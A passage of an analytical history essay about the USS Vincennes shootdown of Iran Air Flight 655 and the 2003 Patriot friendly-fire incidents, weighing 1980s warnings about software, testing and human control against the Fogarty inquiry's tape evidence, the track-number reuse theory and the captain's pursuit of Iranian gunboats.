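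An example with invented figures shows how this happens. Suppose 80% of attackers and 8.9% of harmless aircraft produce a certain radar picture, a ratio of about nine to one. If the display is wrong one time in ten in either direction, it will report that picture for an attacker with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and for a harmless aircraft with probability 0.089 × 0.9 + 0.911 × 0.1 ≈ 0.171. The ratio is now about 4.3 to one. A captain who initially thought that one approaching aircraft in ten was hostile should then put the chance that this one is hostile at about 32%. If he forgets to allow for the display's errors, he will put it at 50%.

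The author called his application of this to the *Vincennes* a house of cards, "unverifiable at best", because nobody knew whether the crew had reasoned with numbers. The ship's radar operators could not judge an aircraft's size at any angle, but he also relied on press reports that Aegis had trouble interpreting the image of an aircraft seen head-on at short range. The arithmetic is sound and Johnson's question was a good one, but neither shows what went wrong on the ship.

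### From Aegis to Star Wars

Peter Zimmerman, a physicist who directed a project on missile defence at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, made the most complete argument connecting the shooting to the missile shield. In *Man in Loop Can Only Be as Flawless as Computers*, published on 18 July, he wrote that AI programs on the *Vincennes* had classified the Airbus as probably hostile and that the captain had simply accepted this classification. He argued that a space-based defence would use larger versions of the same kinds of radar and program. Congress had insisted that a "man in the loop" make the final decision, but Zimmerman argued that this person would see only what the computers showed him and so would have no information with which to second-guess them.

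Zimmerman then described how such an error could start a war. An American computer might mistake a radio transmission from a Soviet satellite for the first shot against the shield. Its designers would have programmed it to err on the side of protecting the United States, so it would recommend firing on Soviet satellites. Soviet computers would classify this as an attempt to destroy the Soviet shield before an attack, and Soviet operators would be just as dependent on their machines. He expected supporters of the shield to answer that engineers could run more simulations and refine the programs. He replied that the crucial events are certain to be ones "we have not anticipated".

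Zimmerman's short article contains all three of the 1980s warnings, although it names no computer scientist. He used the testing history of Aegis as evidence. Its makers had tested it exhaustively in a New Jersey laboratory, and it had been at sea for years, yet it failed the first time it had to fire in combat. At about the same time, Congressman Denny Smith told a television audience that the ship's type of radar had been "flawed almost every time" in recent Navy tests. If Smith was right, the tests had revealed problems beforehand, contrary to Zimmerman's point.

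Zimmerman's premise about the *Vincennes* was wrong, as was the *Post*'s story, because the computer had not judged the airliner hostile. The rest of Zimmerman's argument is that people can't correct a machine if it is their only source of information. Borning had made much the same argument about merged sensor data the year before. The argument was sound before the shooting, but the shooting gave it no further support, because people on the *Vincennes* misread correct information from the machine.

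Similar reasoning also reached readers with no interest in computing. In Sojourners, a magazine of the religious left, Joe Lynch described Rogers as trapped between the information from a $1.2 billion electronic system and the few options it left him. Lynch then discussed the Star Wars plan and the danger that regional conflicts would turn nuclear. He also reported that when Rogers was asked in May 1988 about his ship's posting to the Gulf, he said the worst threat there might be "the possibility of someone making a mistake". If the captain, an admiral and several opponents of the Pentagon all foresaw an accident of this kind, having foreseen it is weak evidence for any one theory of its cause.

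Later critics needed an argument consistent with the inquiry's findings. Chris Hables Gray, who taught computer science, presented "AI at War: The Aegis System in Combat" at a 1990 conference on the implications of advanced computing, and the paper appeared in print in 1996. He restated its argument in *War and Information Technology*, written for CPSR around the time of the 2003 Iraq war. Gray accepts that the crew misread the computer because of scenario fulfilment, the tendency to fit ambiguous data to an attack one already expects. But he argues that people are components of a weapon system, so when human error causes a failure, the whole system has failed, including its "computational elements".

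Gray describes several layers of causes. The displays in the combat information centre were poorly designed, and the crew had trained only for fleet battles against the Soviet Union. He writes that other ships had identified the flight correctly, but the *Vincennes* was in charge because it had the best computer. The broader causes he gives are the doctrine behind the training, the pursuit of small boats into Iranian waters, and American support for Iraq. He also blames the ship's guns, including the Phalanx, an automatic gun for last-ditch defence. He says there is evidence that someone faked tests of the Phalanx's circuit cards, so Rogers could not trust it and had to fire his missiles early.

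CPSR printed a rebuttal by James Nugent with the article, and his argument about the guns is convincing. A cruiser defends itself in layers, starting with long-range missiles and ending with the Phalanx, which has a range of about a mile. Rogers would have used his missiles first even if every gun had been working perfectly. Nugent adds that Gray's own earlier paper had ruled out the loss of a five-inch gun as a factor. He insists that Aegis was never in automatic mode and did what it was supposed to do.

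But Nugent agrees with Gray about the displays and the training. Nobody had tested this situation, a civilian airliner approaching during a surface fight, either in simulation or with a crew. He thinks such a test would very likely have revealed the problems with the displays. This strengthens the case against the Navy's preparations but weakens the warning about testing, because the critics had claimed that realistic tests were impossible, and Nugent describes one that the Navy could have run.

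Gray's own rule has a different weakness, because no accident could ever count in the computer's favour if every human mistake counts as a failure of the computer system. There is still good reason to judge people and machines as a unit, since Ornstein and colleagues had already argued that those that do well separately can do badly together. Gray is one of the few writers on the *Vincennes* who cite the earlier debate. He credits CPSR with a major role in explaining the limits of computer models during the Star Wars years and recommends *Computers in Battle*.

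### Patriot in 2003

Experts likewise explained the Patriot shootings before the inquiries had finished. The first long treatment was Charles Piller's *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, published in the Los Angeles Times on 21 April 2003. Joseph Cirincione, who had directed a congressional assessment of Patriot after the 1991 war, told Piller that the Army should have withdrawn the system after the first shooting until it knew the cause. General Ronald Kadish, the head of the Missile Defense Agency, had told senators on 9 April that the cause might be both human and mechanical, and that people should wait for the investigations.

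Philip Coyle, a former head of operational testing at the Pentagon, asked why Patriot had been shooting at aircraft at all, since no Iraqi aircraft were flying and anything in the air had to be American or British. Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), made the same point about IFF, saying there was never a reason to fire at an aeroplane with Iraq's air force grounded. But an order never to fire at aircraft would not have prevented the shootings even if the crews had obeyed it, because one battery thought it was firing at an anti-radiation missile, and in the other shooting the system had reported a ballistic missile. Coyle made a better suggestion when he said Patriot needed much more restrictive rules of engagement if it could not tell a missile from an aircraft. He also expected investigators to look closely at its automatic mode.

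Tim Carey, a vice-president of Raytheon, the main contractor, assured Piller that two operators worked together to confirm targets in a busy battle, and that "both soldiers have exactly the same display up". By Borning's reasoning, this safeguard is weak because a second person looking at the same wrong symbol lacks the independent reason for doubt that the duty officers had during the false alarm of 1980.

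Piller's sources were mostly worried about testing. The Army had run only four operational tests of its newest missile, the PAC-3. Of the seven PAC-3 missiles in those tests, two destroyed their targets, one struck a glancing blow, and four missed or failed to launch. Two of three older missiles hit their targets, but those were slow drones, and none of the tests involved a Scud. These figures measure how often Patriot hits its target, not how often it picks the wrong one, as it did in the two shootings. Cirincione said that nobody would know whether the country needed a new system "until you realistically test the Patriot", which assumes that a realistic test is possible. Parnas had argued that a realistic test of the missile shield was impossible. Nobody in the article mentions him or any other warning from the 1980s.

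Coyle later moved towards an explanation based on procurement. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes him as saying, after the Defense Science Board had reported, that the Pentagon had never given IFF the importance it gave to expensive, visible weapons.

Postol's 2004 paper, *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, focused instead on the radar. It explained how two similar radars tracking one aircraft in the same mode could create a false target. A radar measures distance by how long its pulse takes to return. If it processes a neighbouring radar's pulse as its own, the path length it calculates is wrong by any difference in the pulses' timing multiplied by the speed of light, plus any difference in the distances they travelled. It then places a "ghost" half that error away from the real aircraft. If this happened, it would be a promising example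 of the warning about unforeseen conditions, because the fault appears only when batteries are close together. But Postol showed only that it could have happened, and he called his account a guess.

### Slayton and the limits of the test range

Rebecca Slayton, a historian of science and technology, has connected the Patriot shootings to the 1980s debate more directly than anyone else discussed here. Her essay for the Federation of American Scientists, *The Fallacy of Proven and Adaptable Defenses* (about 2014), cites Parnas's 1985 paper on why the usual techniques don't make software reliable. She explains the problem using the work of Fred Brooks, a software engineer who wrote in 1987 that programs have an "arbitrary complexity" because they must fit many institutions and machines whose workings follow no general law. Engineers therefore make programs reliable by using them and correcting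 what goes wrong, and a small change in conditions can bring out new errors. For example, when six F-22 fighters first crossed the International Date Line in 2007, their computers crashed, and the pilots had to follow their refuelling tankers back to Hawaii.

Slayton identifies three differences between a test range and a war. First, real targets behave differently from test targets. Patriot had intercepted six targets in tests before the 1991 Gulf War, but Iraqi Scuds broke up and corkscrewed as they fell, and by her figures Patriot missed at least 28 times out of 29. Second, test crews know that the target will come within a few hours, while wartime crews may have to watch for weeks. Third, combat zones contain other aircraft, and she uses this to explain the 2003 shootings.

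She concludes that success in one setting doesn't prove a weapon will work in another, though she grants that Patriot's nine intercepts in 2003 may have proven it against those particular missiles. The friendly-fire cases support her conclusion, but they give less support to the stronger claim that no test could have revealed the danger. Any large exercise includes friendly aircraft, and the Defense Science Board found that the IFF problems had already appeared in training.

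A report of one of her talks, in R&D World's *Who Speaks for Science?*, more bluntly attributes both shootings to "bugs" and moves straight on to the impossibility of rehearsing a nuclear war. But Smith's warning was about programs that faithfully carry out their specifications, and a bug in the ordinary sense is a failure to do so. The difficulty of rehearsing a nuclear war also doesn't explain a mistake in a conventional one. The talk's argument about missile defence was still current after 2003. Halpern (2005), in *Buggy Software and Missile Defense*, names Parnas among the eminent computer scientists who had been making it for years, and calls it "straightforward and even plausible".

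In *Arguments that Count*, Slayton writes that physicists and computer scientists argued differently about the risks of missile defence because their disciplines had trained them to notice different things. Comments on the shootings show a similar pattern. Boyd and Denny Smith, who knew combat aircraft, wanted someone to look at the target. Mesard, who worked in software, asked about specifications, and Coyle, a tester, asked about rules and trials. Postol, a physicist, drew the paths of radar pulses. Each may have noticed a real problem, but a diagnosis that matches the speaker's profession so closely needs evidence from the accident itself.

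### Control in name only

By the 2010s the argument had moved from missile shields to autonomous weapons. In his preface to Hawley's 2017 report, Paul Scharre recommended the Army's long experience with automation as a guide for the Pentagon, which wanted more of it. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists the two shootings as incidents 444 and 445, so a broad definition of AI, once disputed on AIList, has evidently prevailed. The entries include The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004), in which readers discussed the weapon's mixed record. The database's title for the Tornado case wrongly assigns the battery to the US Air Force.

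In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), the international relations scholars Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts catalogue the automated features of 28 air-defence systems and examine five disasters: Flight 655, the two Patriot shootings, and the airliners shot down over Ukraine in 2014 and Tehran in 2020. They argue that a person can be formally in charge but have little meaningful control. Designers automate tasks one software update at a time, until the operator has almost nothing to do except judge, within moments, whether a system too complex to understand has made a mistake. Bode and Watts also think armed forces have come to accept this small role as normal without ever openly deciding to.

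In *Meaning-less Human Control*, a report published with the campaigning organisation Drone Wars UK, Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts argue that control is meaningful only if operators understand how the system chooses targets and where it is weak, know what is happening around them, and can question the machine's output. They want a treaty to require all three. These conditions can be checked against a particular engagement, and they are harder to satisfy than a rule that merely demands a human decision. The report quotes Hawley's remark that the American requirement for human control of missile defences may amount to little more than "having a warm body" at the console.

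Bode and Watts present the Patriot incidents as cases of over-trust, since crews accepted the software's output. They note that others have called the *Vincennes* a case of under-trust, because the crew disregarded correct information. (In one passage they mistakenly write that the instruments correctly showed the airliner descending, though elsewhere they rightly say it was ascending.) A theory that explains both too much trust and too little could explain any failure. They answer that both errors come from requiring operators to know exactly when to trust the machine, which is impossible. This is reasonable, but it would be more convincing if they had also studied engagements in which operators judged correctly. All five of their cases are failures, so they can't show how often human control works.

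They also overstate the shortage of time. In their summary, they say operators have "only a few seconds" to decide, but the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, and the officers of the *Vincennes* had several. The cases better support their points about understanding and information. They write that a complex weapon has too many possible interactions for anyone to test them all, which is very close to what Parnas wrote in 1985. But they take this point from a 2016 report by Scharre, and their account of automation from Hawley and other specialists in how people work with machines. Like Bainbridge in 1983, they reached the warning about the human check largely through psychology.

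More recently, Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) blames software but does not accept that its failures are unforeseeable. The *Vincennes* and the 2003 Patriot shootings are two of his four case studies of how the armed forces acquire software. His theory is that accidents come from a gap between the people who will use a system and the contractors who write its programs. He introduces it with an earlier Patriot failure at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, in February 1991. A battery's computer timing had drifted during long continuous operation, and the battery missed a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers.

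Slayton uses the same event as evidence that testing on ranges misses faults, since the drift never appeared while crews restarted the computer every few hours. Ding stresses that specialists knew about the problem and had already written a correction, but gave it low priority because they doubted that soldiers would run the computer for so long without restarting it. In his account, they understood the program but misjudged its users, a mistake that talking to a Patriot crew could have corrected.

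## What the ship's recorded data showed

In July 1988 the critics could only guess what the computers on the *Vincennes* had displayed, but the ship had recorded most of it. A courier took the Aegis data tapes off the ship on 5 July, and the Naval Surface Warfare Center in Dahlgren, Virginia, signed for them the next day. They were probably there when Chaz Heritage asked in the RISKS Digest where the data tape was. The center's analysts copied everything except a small part of one unimportant tape, and the head of its Aegis office thought the data were as good as any his people had worked with.

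Rear Admiral William Fogarty, appointed by General Crist to investigate, based his report mainly on this record. He held hearings in Bahrain from 13 to 19 July and signed the report on 28 July. The version the US Department of Defense released includes endorsements by Crist and Admiral Crowe. The report's central finding is that Aegis had correct data showing the airliner climbing, while several crew members reported that it was descending.

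### What the tapes covered

The tapes came from the radar's computer and from the computers that kept the tracks and controlled the weapons. They gave every track's position, speed, altitude and IFF replies, second by second, and the data messages that the ship exchanged with others. They also recorded most console operators' button presses, so the analysts could work out which aircraft an operator had selected and what his small readout then displayed.

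But the analysts could not recover what the captain, the air-warfare officer beside him or the tactical action officer had selected on their displays, because the system that ran the displays left no usable record. *Reconstructing Combat Decisions* (Roberts, 1992) notes that the ship taped its radio circuits but not its internal voice circuits. Fogarty therefore had only the crew's memories of what they had said to one another inside the combat information centre.

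His team merged the tapes and the testimony into one timeline and underlined whatever came from the tapes, so readers can easily tell measurements from recollections. The timing of remembered events is less certain because the team had to estimate some of the times.

### The climb and the reported descent

Two separate measurements show that the airliner climbed steadily from take-off until the first missile hit it. The ship's radar measured the airliner's final altitude as 13,500 feet, and the last altitude sent by the airliner's own transponder, three seconds earlier, was 12,900 feet. The table compares some of the recorded figures with what people on the *Vincennes* later remembered.

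| Greenwich time | Range (nautical miles) | Recorded altitude (feet) | Recorded speed (knots) | What crew members recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 06:48 | 44 | 2,500 | 232 | No altitude |
| 06:49 | 40 | 4,000 | 303 | Air-warfare officer: 9,800 feet at 38 to 40 miles |
| 06:51 | 29 | 7,000 | 350 | Display assistant: 8,000 feet and descending |
| 06:52 | 25 | 8,400 | not given | Radar tracker: 12,000 feet |
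| 06:53 | 16 | 11,230 | 371 | Tactical information coordinator: 11,000 feet at 15 miles; an air controller: 7,700 feet at 15 miles |
| 06:54 | 12 | 12,370 | 380 | Identification supervisor: 7,800 feet, descending, 445 knots |
| 06:54 | 10 | 12,950 | 385 | Radar tracker: 7,800 feet |
| 06:54 | 8 | 13,500 | 383 | Missile supervisor: 7,000 feet |

The crew remembered early altitudes that the airliner had not yet reached and late altitudes that were too low, so they remembered it descending.

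The ship's radio warnings are better evidence than these memories, because they were sent at the time and other ships heard them. Between 06:49 and 06:52, the *Vincennes* broadcast warnings that gave the aircraft's altitude as 4,000 feet, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000. Each figure matched the Aegis data, so some of the crew were reading their consoles correctly, and reporting the climb by radio, until the aircraft was 20 miles away. One of them seems to have been the radar tracker, who said he gave the warnings on the military frequency. A warning on that frequency at 06:52 gave 9,000 feet, but he later remembered 12,000 for the same minute. He also remembered giving speeds about 100 knots slower than those broadcast on the civilian frequency, but the speeds in the two sets of warnings were nearly the same.

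Several people remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet, and the radar tracker said he could not get the number out of his mind. Fogarty's team found that it probably came from Aegis data for 33 seconds after the missile struck, when the aircraft was at 7,800 feet and falling towards the sea. That evening, the ship's written account of the action listed the aircraft at 7,800 feet and descending, with a speed of 445 knots. Investigators began interviewing the crew three days later, so some witnesses may have been remembering the account as much as what they had seen on the screen.

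The same errors reached the public in Crowe's first statement, which the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared with Fogarty's findings. Crowe said the aircraft was diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, at more than 500 miles an hour and outside its air corridor. A speed of 445 knots is about 512 miles an hour, so his figures appear to be the ship's own report in different units.

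The crew of the frigate *Sides*, about 18 miles from the *Vincennes*, also misremembered some details, even though their ship was not in the gunfight. They correctly remembered a climbing aircraft with a civilian code, but one operator put the airliner's speed at 480 knots when Aegis recorded 232, and another put its altitude at about 10,000 feet when it was at 2,500. Wrong numbers in testimony are therefore weak evidence of what a person saw on his screen at the time.

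### How an airliner acquired a military code

The crew identified the aircraft as an F-14 mainly because of one IFF reply, Mode 2 with the code 1100, which the ship's intelligence said Iranian F-14s used. The airliner sent Mode 3, code 6760, throughout the flight and never sent the Mode 2 reply. Airbus had never delivered an aircraft with Mode 2 equipment.

Fogarty's explanation depends on the separate IFF panel, whose range setting did not follow a moving aircraft. The identification supervisor selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. Its symbol moved towards the ship, but the panel still covered the area around the airport, where military aircraft were parked. If one of them replied to the ship's query, its code would have appeared on his panel while he had the airliner selected. He announced a possible F-14 to everyone on the internal circuit.

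A parked aircraft more than 40 miles away would normally be below the radio horizon. But that morning a layer of air over the sea was bending radio waves back towards the surface, an effect called ducting that let signals travel unusually far. Crist found this explanation plausible, though nobody could verify which aircraft had replied. Fogarty also suggested that the crew might have confused Mode 2, code 1100, with Mode 1, code 11, which an Iranian C-130 transport was sending. The C-130 took off at almost the same time as the ship fired its missiles, so it might explain some later memories, but not a report made four minutes earlier.

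The track file in Aegis never contained the Mode 2 reply. The panel could show replies that the computer had not matched to any track, and the supervisor matched this one in his head. The tactical information coordinator then queried the aircraft again and got only Mode 3, but nobody withdrew the F-14 identification. An operator had meanwhile typed "F-14" beside the track on the large screens in front of the captain. These screens, the most prominent displays in the room, therefore showed an identification that a person had got wrong. They could not show that the aircraft was climbing, which might have led someone to question the identification.

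Crowe thought the mistake had changed little. Without it, he argued, the aircraft would have kept its first label, "unknown-assumed enemy", and the captain would have had to treat it the same way. Iranian fighters had sent no codes on 18 April, and an attacker could send a civilian code as a disguise. Crowe was right that a single code cannot prove what an aircraft is. But Crist wrote that after the announcement the air-defence team was convinced it was facing an F-14, and a convinced team will judge later reports differently from one that is still unsure.

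### Stress and scenario fulfilment

Once Fogarty saw how far the testimony diverged from the tapes, he asked the Navy for a psychiatrist and a physiologist. Drawing on their conclusions, he suggested that "stress, task fixation, and unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major part. He applied the term "scenario fulfilment" to the tactical information coordinator in particular, who seems to have fitted what followed the Mode 2 report to the attack he expected. The tactical information coordinator also thought that the anti-air warfare coordinator, who was new to the job, was a weak leader, and began to take the lead himself.

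According to Crist, the coordinator thought the gunboats were distracting the senior officers, so he broke in on the voice circuit whenever he could to tell them that the aircraft was closing. Towards the end he was reportedly shouting. Crist says the coordinator could not have got the descent he reported from his readout, because the altitude shown there was increasing. The air-warfare officer repeated the report of a descent to the captain and said afterwards that he had no reason to doubt men he had worked with.

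Crist blamed the air-warfare officer for not looking at the console in front of him, which Crist said would have shown at once that the airliner was climbing. The tapes cannot confirm this. The officer's readout would have given the airliner's altitude only if he had selected the airliner, and the tapes show only what the tactical information coordinator had selected. Crist gave the officer a letter of censure, which the Secretary of Defense withdrew on Crowe's advice.

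The best objection to the official diagnosis comes from the Navy's own doctors. Captain Rogers quotes their draft report in his 1992 memoir, and Roberts repeats the passage. The doctors thought it "highly implausible" that five or more experienced people would all misread their displays in the same way. They found no mental illness among the crew and recommended no changes. According to Roberts's dates, the doctors left the ship on 7 August, ten days after Fogarty signed his report, so the two reports may not be based on the same examination.

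This objection assumes that the five reached the same conclusion separately, which they may not have. Crowe noted that three others had supported the tactical information coordinator but might not have done so independently. They shared voice circuits, and one man's repeated report, a number that appeared on the screens after the impact and a written account containing that number could have produced five similar memories, even if not all five had misread something before the missiles were fired.

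Roberts makes a sounder complaint about how others later used the diagnosis of stress. Fogarty had offered it as a possibility, but by October psychologists were telling Congress that stress had clearly contributed, and Congress then paid for a research programme on decisions under stress. The psychologists were relying on Fogarty's report and its endorsements, which contained no new evidence that he had been right.

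The senior officers also disagreed about whether the false reports of descent had affected the decision to fire. Crist thought the last report might have been pivotal. Crowe thought it unlikely to have determined the decision, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still have attacked. Fogarty wrote that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's information.

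The times support Crowe a little. Aegis recorded the aircraft at 12 miles at the start of 06:54, closing at just over six miles a minute. The order to fire came five seconds later, when the aircraft was about 11.5 miles away. The tactical information coordinator remembered reporting the descent at 11 miles, possibly at 10, and at 9. If he remembered the ranges correctly, all of those reports came after the order. Crowe put the coordinator's first report earlier, between 15 and 12 miles, which would have given the captain 20 to 30 seconds to hear it. Others may also have reported a descent before then, but without a recording of the voice circuit nobody can say what the captain heard before he decided.

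### The track number that changed hands

Rogers has a different explanation, in which the crew read their screens correctly but were looking at the wrong aircraft. Kristen Dotterway, an Air Force captain studying at the Naval Postgraduate School, worked it out in detail with his help. Her master's thesis, Dotterway (1992), in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, starts from the way American ships shared track numbers over a radio data link. Each ship had its own block of numbers. The *Vincennes* had 4400 to 4576 and the *Sides* had 3400 to 3576. In her account, events ran as follows:

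1. Both ships detected the airliner at almost the same time. The *Vincennes* labelled it 4474.
2. The *Sides* labelled it 4130, which was outside its block, then dropped off the link, rejoined and reported the aircraft again as 4131.
3. The Aegis computer recognised that the two ships were tracking one aircraft. It adopted 4131 as the common number and released 4474 for reuse. Nothing on the consoles alerted the operators to the change.
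4. In the Gulf of Oman, the destroyer *Spruance* gave the number 4474 to an American A-6 attack aircraft. The British destroyer *Manchester* then joined the link used by the *Vincennes* and brought that track with it.
5. When the airliner was 20 miles away, Rogers asked, "What is 4474 doing?" Somebody typed in the number and told him that the aircraft was descending from 12,000 feet at 459 knots.

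An operator could look up an aircraft by moving a cursor to its symbol or by typing its number. Both methods brought up the airliner's data until its number changed. After that, an operator who put his cursor on the approaching symbol at 20 miles would have read 10,000 feet and 360 knots, but one who typed the old number, 4474, would have got the A-6's data.

The tapes confirm that this second result occurred at least once. In the minute from 06:52, the operator of one fire-control console selected track 4474 for five seconds. The aircraft was 110 miles away to the south-east, at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. Fogarty's timeline includes the entry but does not explain it. He did conclude that no two aircraft had shared the number 4131 on the link, but that doesn't answer Rogers, whose account concerns the reuse of 4474. Rogers says that he told the investigators about the number change, and Roberts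 could find no sign that they used the information. (Roberts supervised Dotterway's thesis, so her interest in it is not independent support.)

The speeds are the best evidence for Dotterway's theory. The airliner never exceeded 385 knots before the missile hit it, yet the identification supervisor remembered 445 and the man giving warnings on the civilian frequency remembered 450. Both figures are within three knots of the speed recorded for track 4474, and mistaking range for altitude would not explain them. But the operator on the *Sides* remembered 480 knots without any track mix-up to explain it, so the match may be a coincidence.

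Timing is a bigger difficulty, because Aegis dropped track 4474 forty seconds after the operator looked at it, by about 06:53:45 at the latest, some 20 seconds before the order to fire. The identification supervisor placed his reading a minute before launch, when the track number might still have been in the system. But anyone who remembered a low altitude at launch can't have got it from this track. Anyone who did take the altitude from this track would also have had to overlook the range and bearing on the same readout, which put the aircraft 110 miles away in another direction.

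Dotterway tried to support the theory with statistics. Among 18 remembered altitudes, she found only a weak tendency to fall with time, with a correlation of −0.49 (−1 would mean a perfectly straight downward line). She then removed nine of them, mostly because they agreed with what Aegis had recorded for the airliner. The correlation among the rest was −0.84, which she took as evidence of a second, descending aircraft.

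This method would tend to find a descent whether or not there was a second aircraft, because removing the memories that match a climb makes the rest look more like a descent. The result also depends heavily on the radar tracker's 12,000 feet, the only high altitude among the nine left. Without it, the correlation weakens to about −0.46, no stronger than the one she started with. The tracker's memory of that minute is doubtful, since a warning on his own frequency gave 9,000 feet.

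The tapes therefore show that the number was reassigned from one aircraft to another and that one operator looked at the wrong aircraft for five seconds. They do not contain Rogers's question or the answer he got. Rogers is the source for the claims that the second aircraft was an A-6 and that it was descending. The theory also does not explain the Mode 2 code. More than five years after the shooting, a later paper on the same question, *The Vicennes incident*, still treats the switched numbers as only one possible explanation.

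Even so, the number change was a hazard whether or not it misled anyone that morning. People in the room referred to aircraft by track number, but the computer could change an aircraft's number in the middle of an engagement, and another ship could then give the old number to a different aircraft. The tactical information coordinator noticed the change when the airliner was still more than 30 miles away, but Captain Rogers, by his own account, did not.

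### Range read as altitude

Fogarty had a simpler technical explanation for the reported descent. He thought that the tactical information coordinator might have called out only the range, which others took for altitude, or might have mixed up the two numbers on his readout. The coordinator's testimony fits this well. He remembered a correct altitude of 11,000 feet at 15 miles, no change until 11 miles, and then 10,000 feet at 10 miles. Crist wrote that the coordinator had reported a loss of 1,000 feet per mile. If somebody read miles as thousands of feet, an aircraft whose range fell from 11 miles to 10 and then 9 would appear to descend at exactly that rate.

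This explanation requires only one confused person and no second aircraft. It doesn't account for the operators who remembered 7,700 or 7,800 feet at 15 miles, but the altitude recorded after the impact may explain those figures. Together, the two explanations account for most of the false altitudes, but not for the speeds. They are also compatible with scenario fulfilment, because a man who expects an attack is less likely to notice that he has called out the wrong number.

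The display made such a slip easier. The small readout gave an aircraft's current altitude but not whether it was climbing or descending. To find out, an operator had to look twice and remember the first number while following other aircraft and listening to a crowded voice circuit. Crowe and Secretary of Defense Frank Carlucci watched a partial reconstruction on a mock-up of the Aegis consoles at Wallops Island. Crowe then recommended that the Navy look into putting the word "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens, so that the captain and his assistants would not have to shift their attention between displays.

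The engineer Matt Jaffe says that he had argued for a rate-of-climb display and that his managers refused. If so, someone saw the need before the Navy's investigators did, and the display was left out deliberately. His account does not show that it would have changed the outcome. Rogers had kept his own display set to the gunboats and relied on what others told him about aircraft, so an arrow beside the track would have helped only if the air-warfare officer or someone else reporting to him had noticed it.

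### "It functioned as designed"

Before the report came out, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* described leaked findings that cleared Aegis and blamed its operators. The report calls the system's performance excellent and adds that "it functioned as designed". The tapes support this assessment insofar as they show that the radar and computers measured the aircraft correctly.

This does not mean that only the crew failed. *Machine Failing* points out that investigators who clear software this way usually count it as failing only when the code does not meet its written requirements. By that definition, a display can omit what the captain most needs and still work perfectly. The IFF panel worked as designed when it kept receiving signals from the airport, and so did the computer when it changed the airliner's track number without alerting anyone. In both cases, someone had to keep track of something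 the equipment could have handled or announced itself.

Whatever it said about blame, the Pentagon also treated the design as part of the problem. Fogarty recommended that the Navy look for a way to make the panel's range setting follow the selected aircraft, and that it reconsider leaving altitude off the large screens. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that Carlucci promised changes to the displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators.

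But the display's flaws shouldn't excuse everyone. The altitude was on the readouts, some operators read it correctly, and the combat information centre officer called out that the aircraft might be commercial. The captain raised his hand to acknowledge him. A better display would have made the mistake less likely, but the crew could have avoided it with the one they had.

Of the three warnings from the 1980s, the record bears most on the one about unforeseen conditions. That warning describes a failure in which the hardware works and the program follows its specification, but the specification is wrong about something nobody had considered. The ship's system met the first two conditions, but it is less clear that it met the third. Fogarty wrote that the Navy's tools for telling friend from enemy were meant mainly for the open ocean, and that its weapons "can reach further and often react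 more quickly than sensors can evaluate." In the Gulf, air routes covered at least half of the navigable water, and more than 1,700 commercial flights a week passed through one control centre. The Navy knew this and had briefed the ship's officers on it. The equipment did not suit these conditions, but the people who sent it there could have foreseen them.

The warning about human checks on computers fits the *Vincennes* poorly, because the computer gave no wrong answer for a person to catch. People made the initial mistakes, and those who could have caught them relied on what others told them instead of the measurements. Borning had worried that computers would merge so much data that officers would lose any independent source. On the *Vincennes*, the computer was that source, but hardly anyone checked its data again in the final minute.

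On the warning about testing, Fogarty's advice supports James Nugent's point that the Navy could have rehearsed this situation. Fogarty suggested that the Navy's live missile exercises include some target drones that flew along airliners' routes and sent civilian codes, close to other drones that simulated an attack.

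## What witnesses said about the captain and his orders

When Flight 655 took off, the *Vincennes*, a cruiser designed to protect aircraft carriers, was chasing speedboats. The ship's tapes record what its radar measured, but not the reason for the chase. Several naval officers and journalists came to believe that the chase mattered more than anything the computers did, and they blamed an aggressive captain and orders that left him free to shoot first. If they were right, the same disaster could have happened on a ship with much simpler equipment.

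### The pursuit of the gunboats

In 1988 the American government described the gunfight as self-defence. Crowe wrote that the Iranians had started it, and Vice President George Bush told the United Nations that the *Vincennes* had gone to help a merchant ship. In July 1992 *Newsweek* challenged this version in "Sea of Lies", a cover story by John Barry and Roger Charles that alleged an official cover-up. The journalist David Evans set out the case against Captain Rogers in a 1993 study for the U.S. Naval Institute. He used interviews, sworn testimony and a video that a Navy camera team had shot from the ship's bridge. By the ship's clock, the main events were:

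- **About 09:15:** The cruiser's helicopter reports fire from an Iranian boat, and the ship heads north at high speed.
- **09:39:** Rogers asks for permission to fire on boats that he says are closing on his ships.
- **About 09:40:** The *Vincennes* and the *Elmer Montgomery* cross into Iranian territorial waters.
- **09:41:** Rogers receives permission.
- **09:42:** The boats turn towards the American ships.
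- **09:43:** The *Vincennes* opens fire.
- **09:47:** Flight 655 takes off.

The most damaging entry is the boats' turn at 09:42, which became public only when Crowe mentioned it to a congressional committee in 1992. If he remembered it correctly, Rogers had permission to fire before the boats turned towards him. Rear Admiral Anthony Less, who commanded the American task force in the Gulf, had first asked whether the boats were leaving, and the crew of the *Vincennes* replied that they were closing. That may have been true in a narrow sense, since the distance would also shrink if the cruiser was chasing the boats. According to Cox, Less did not know that the cruiser was in Iranian waters.

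The rules allowed a ship to follow attackers into those waters only while they remained an imminent threat. The attack was a burst of about ten rounds in front of the helicopter, and Cox thinks it was probably a warning. The pilot, Lieutenant Mark Collier, told Fogarty's investigators under oath that he had gone closer to the boats than his orders allowed, but denied it in a letter to *Newsweek* four years later. The breach is less clear than Evans suggests, because the rules let helicopters go closer to identify a vessel.

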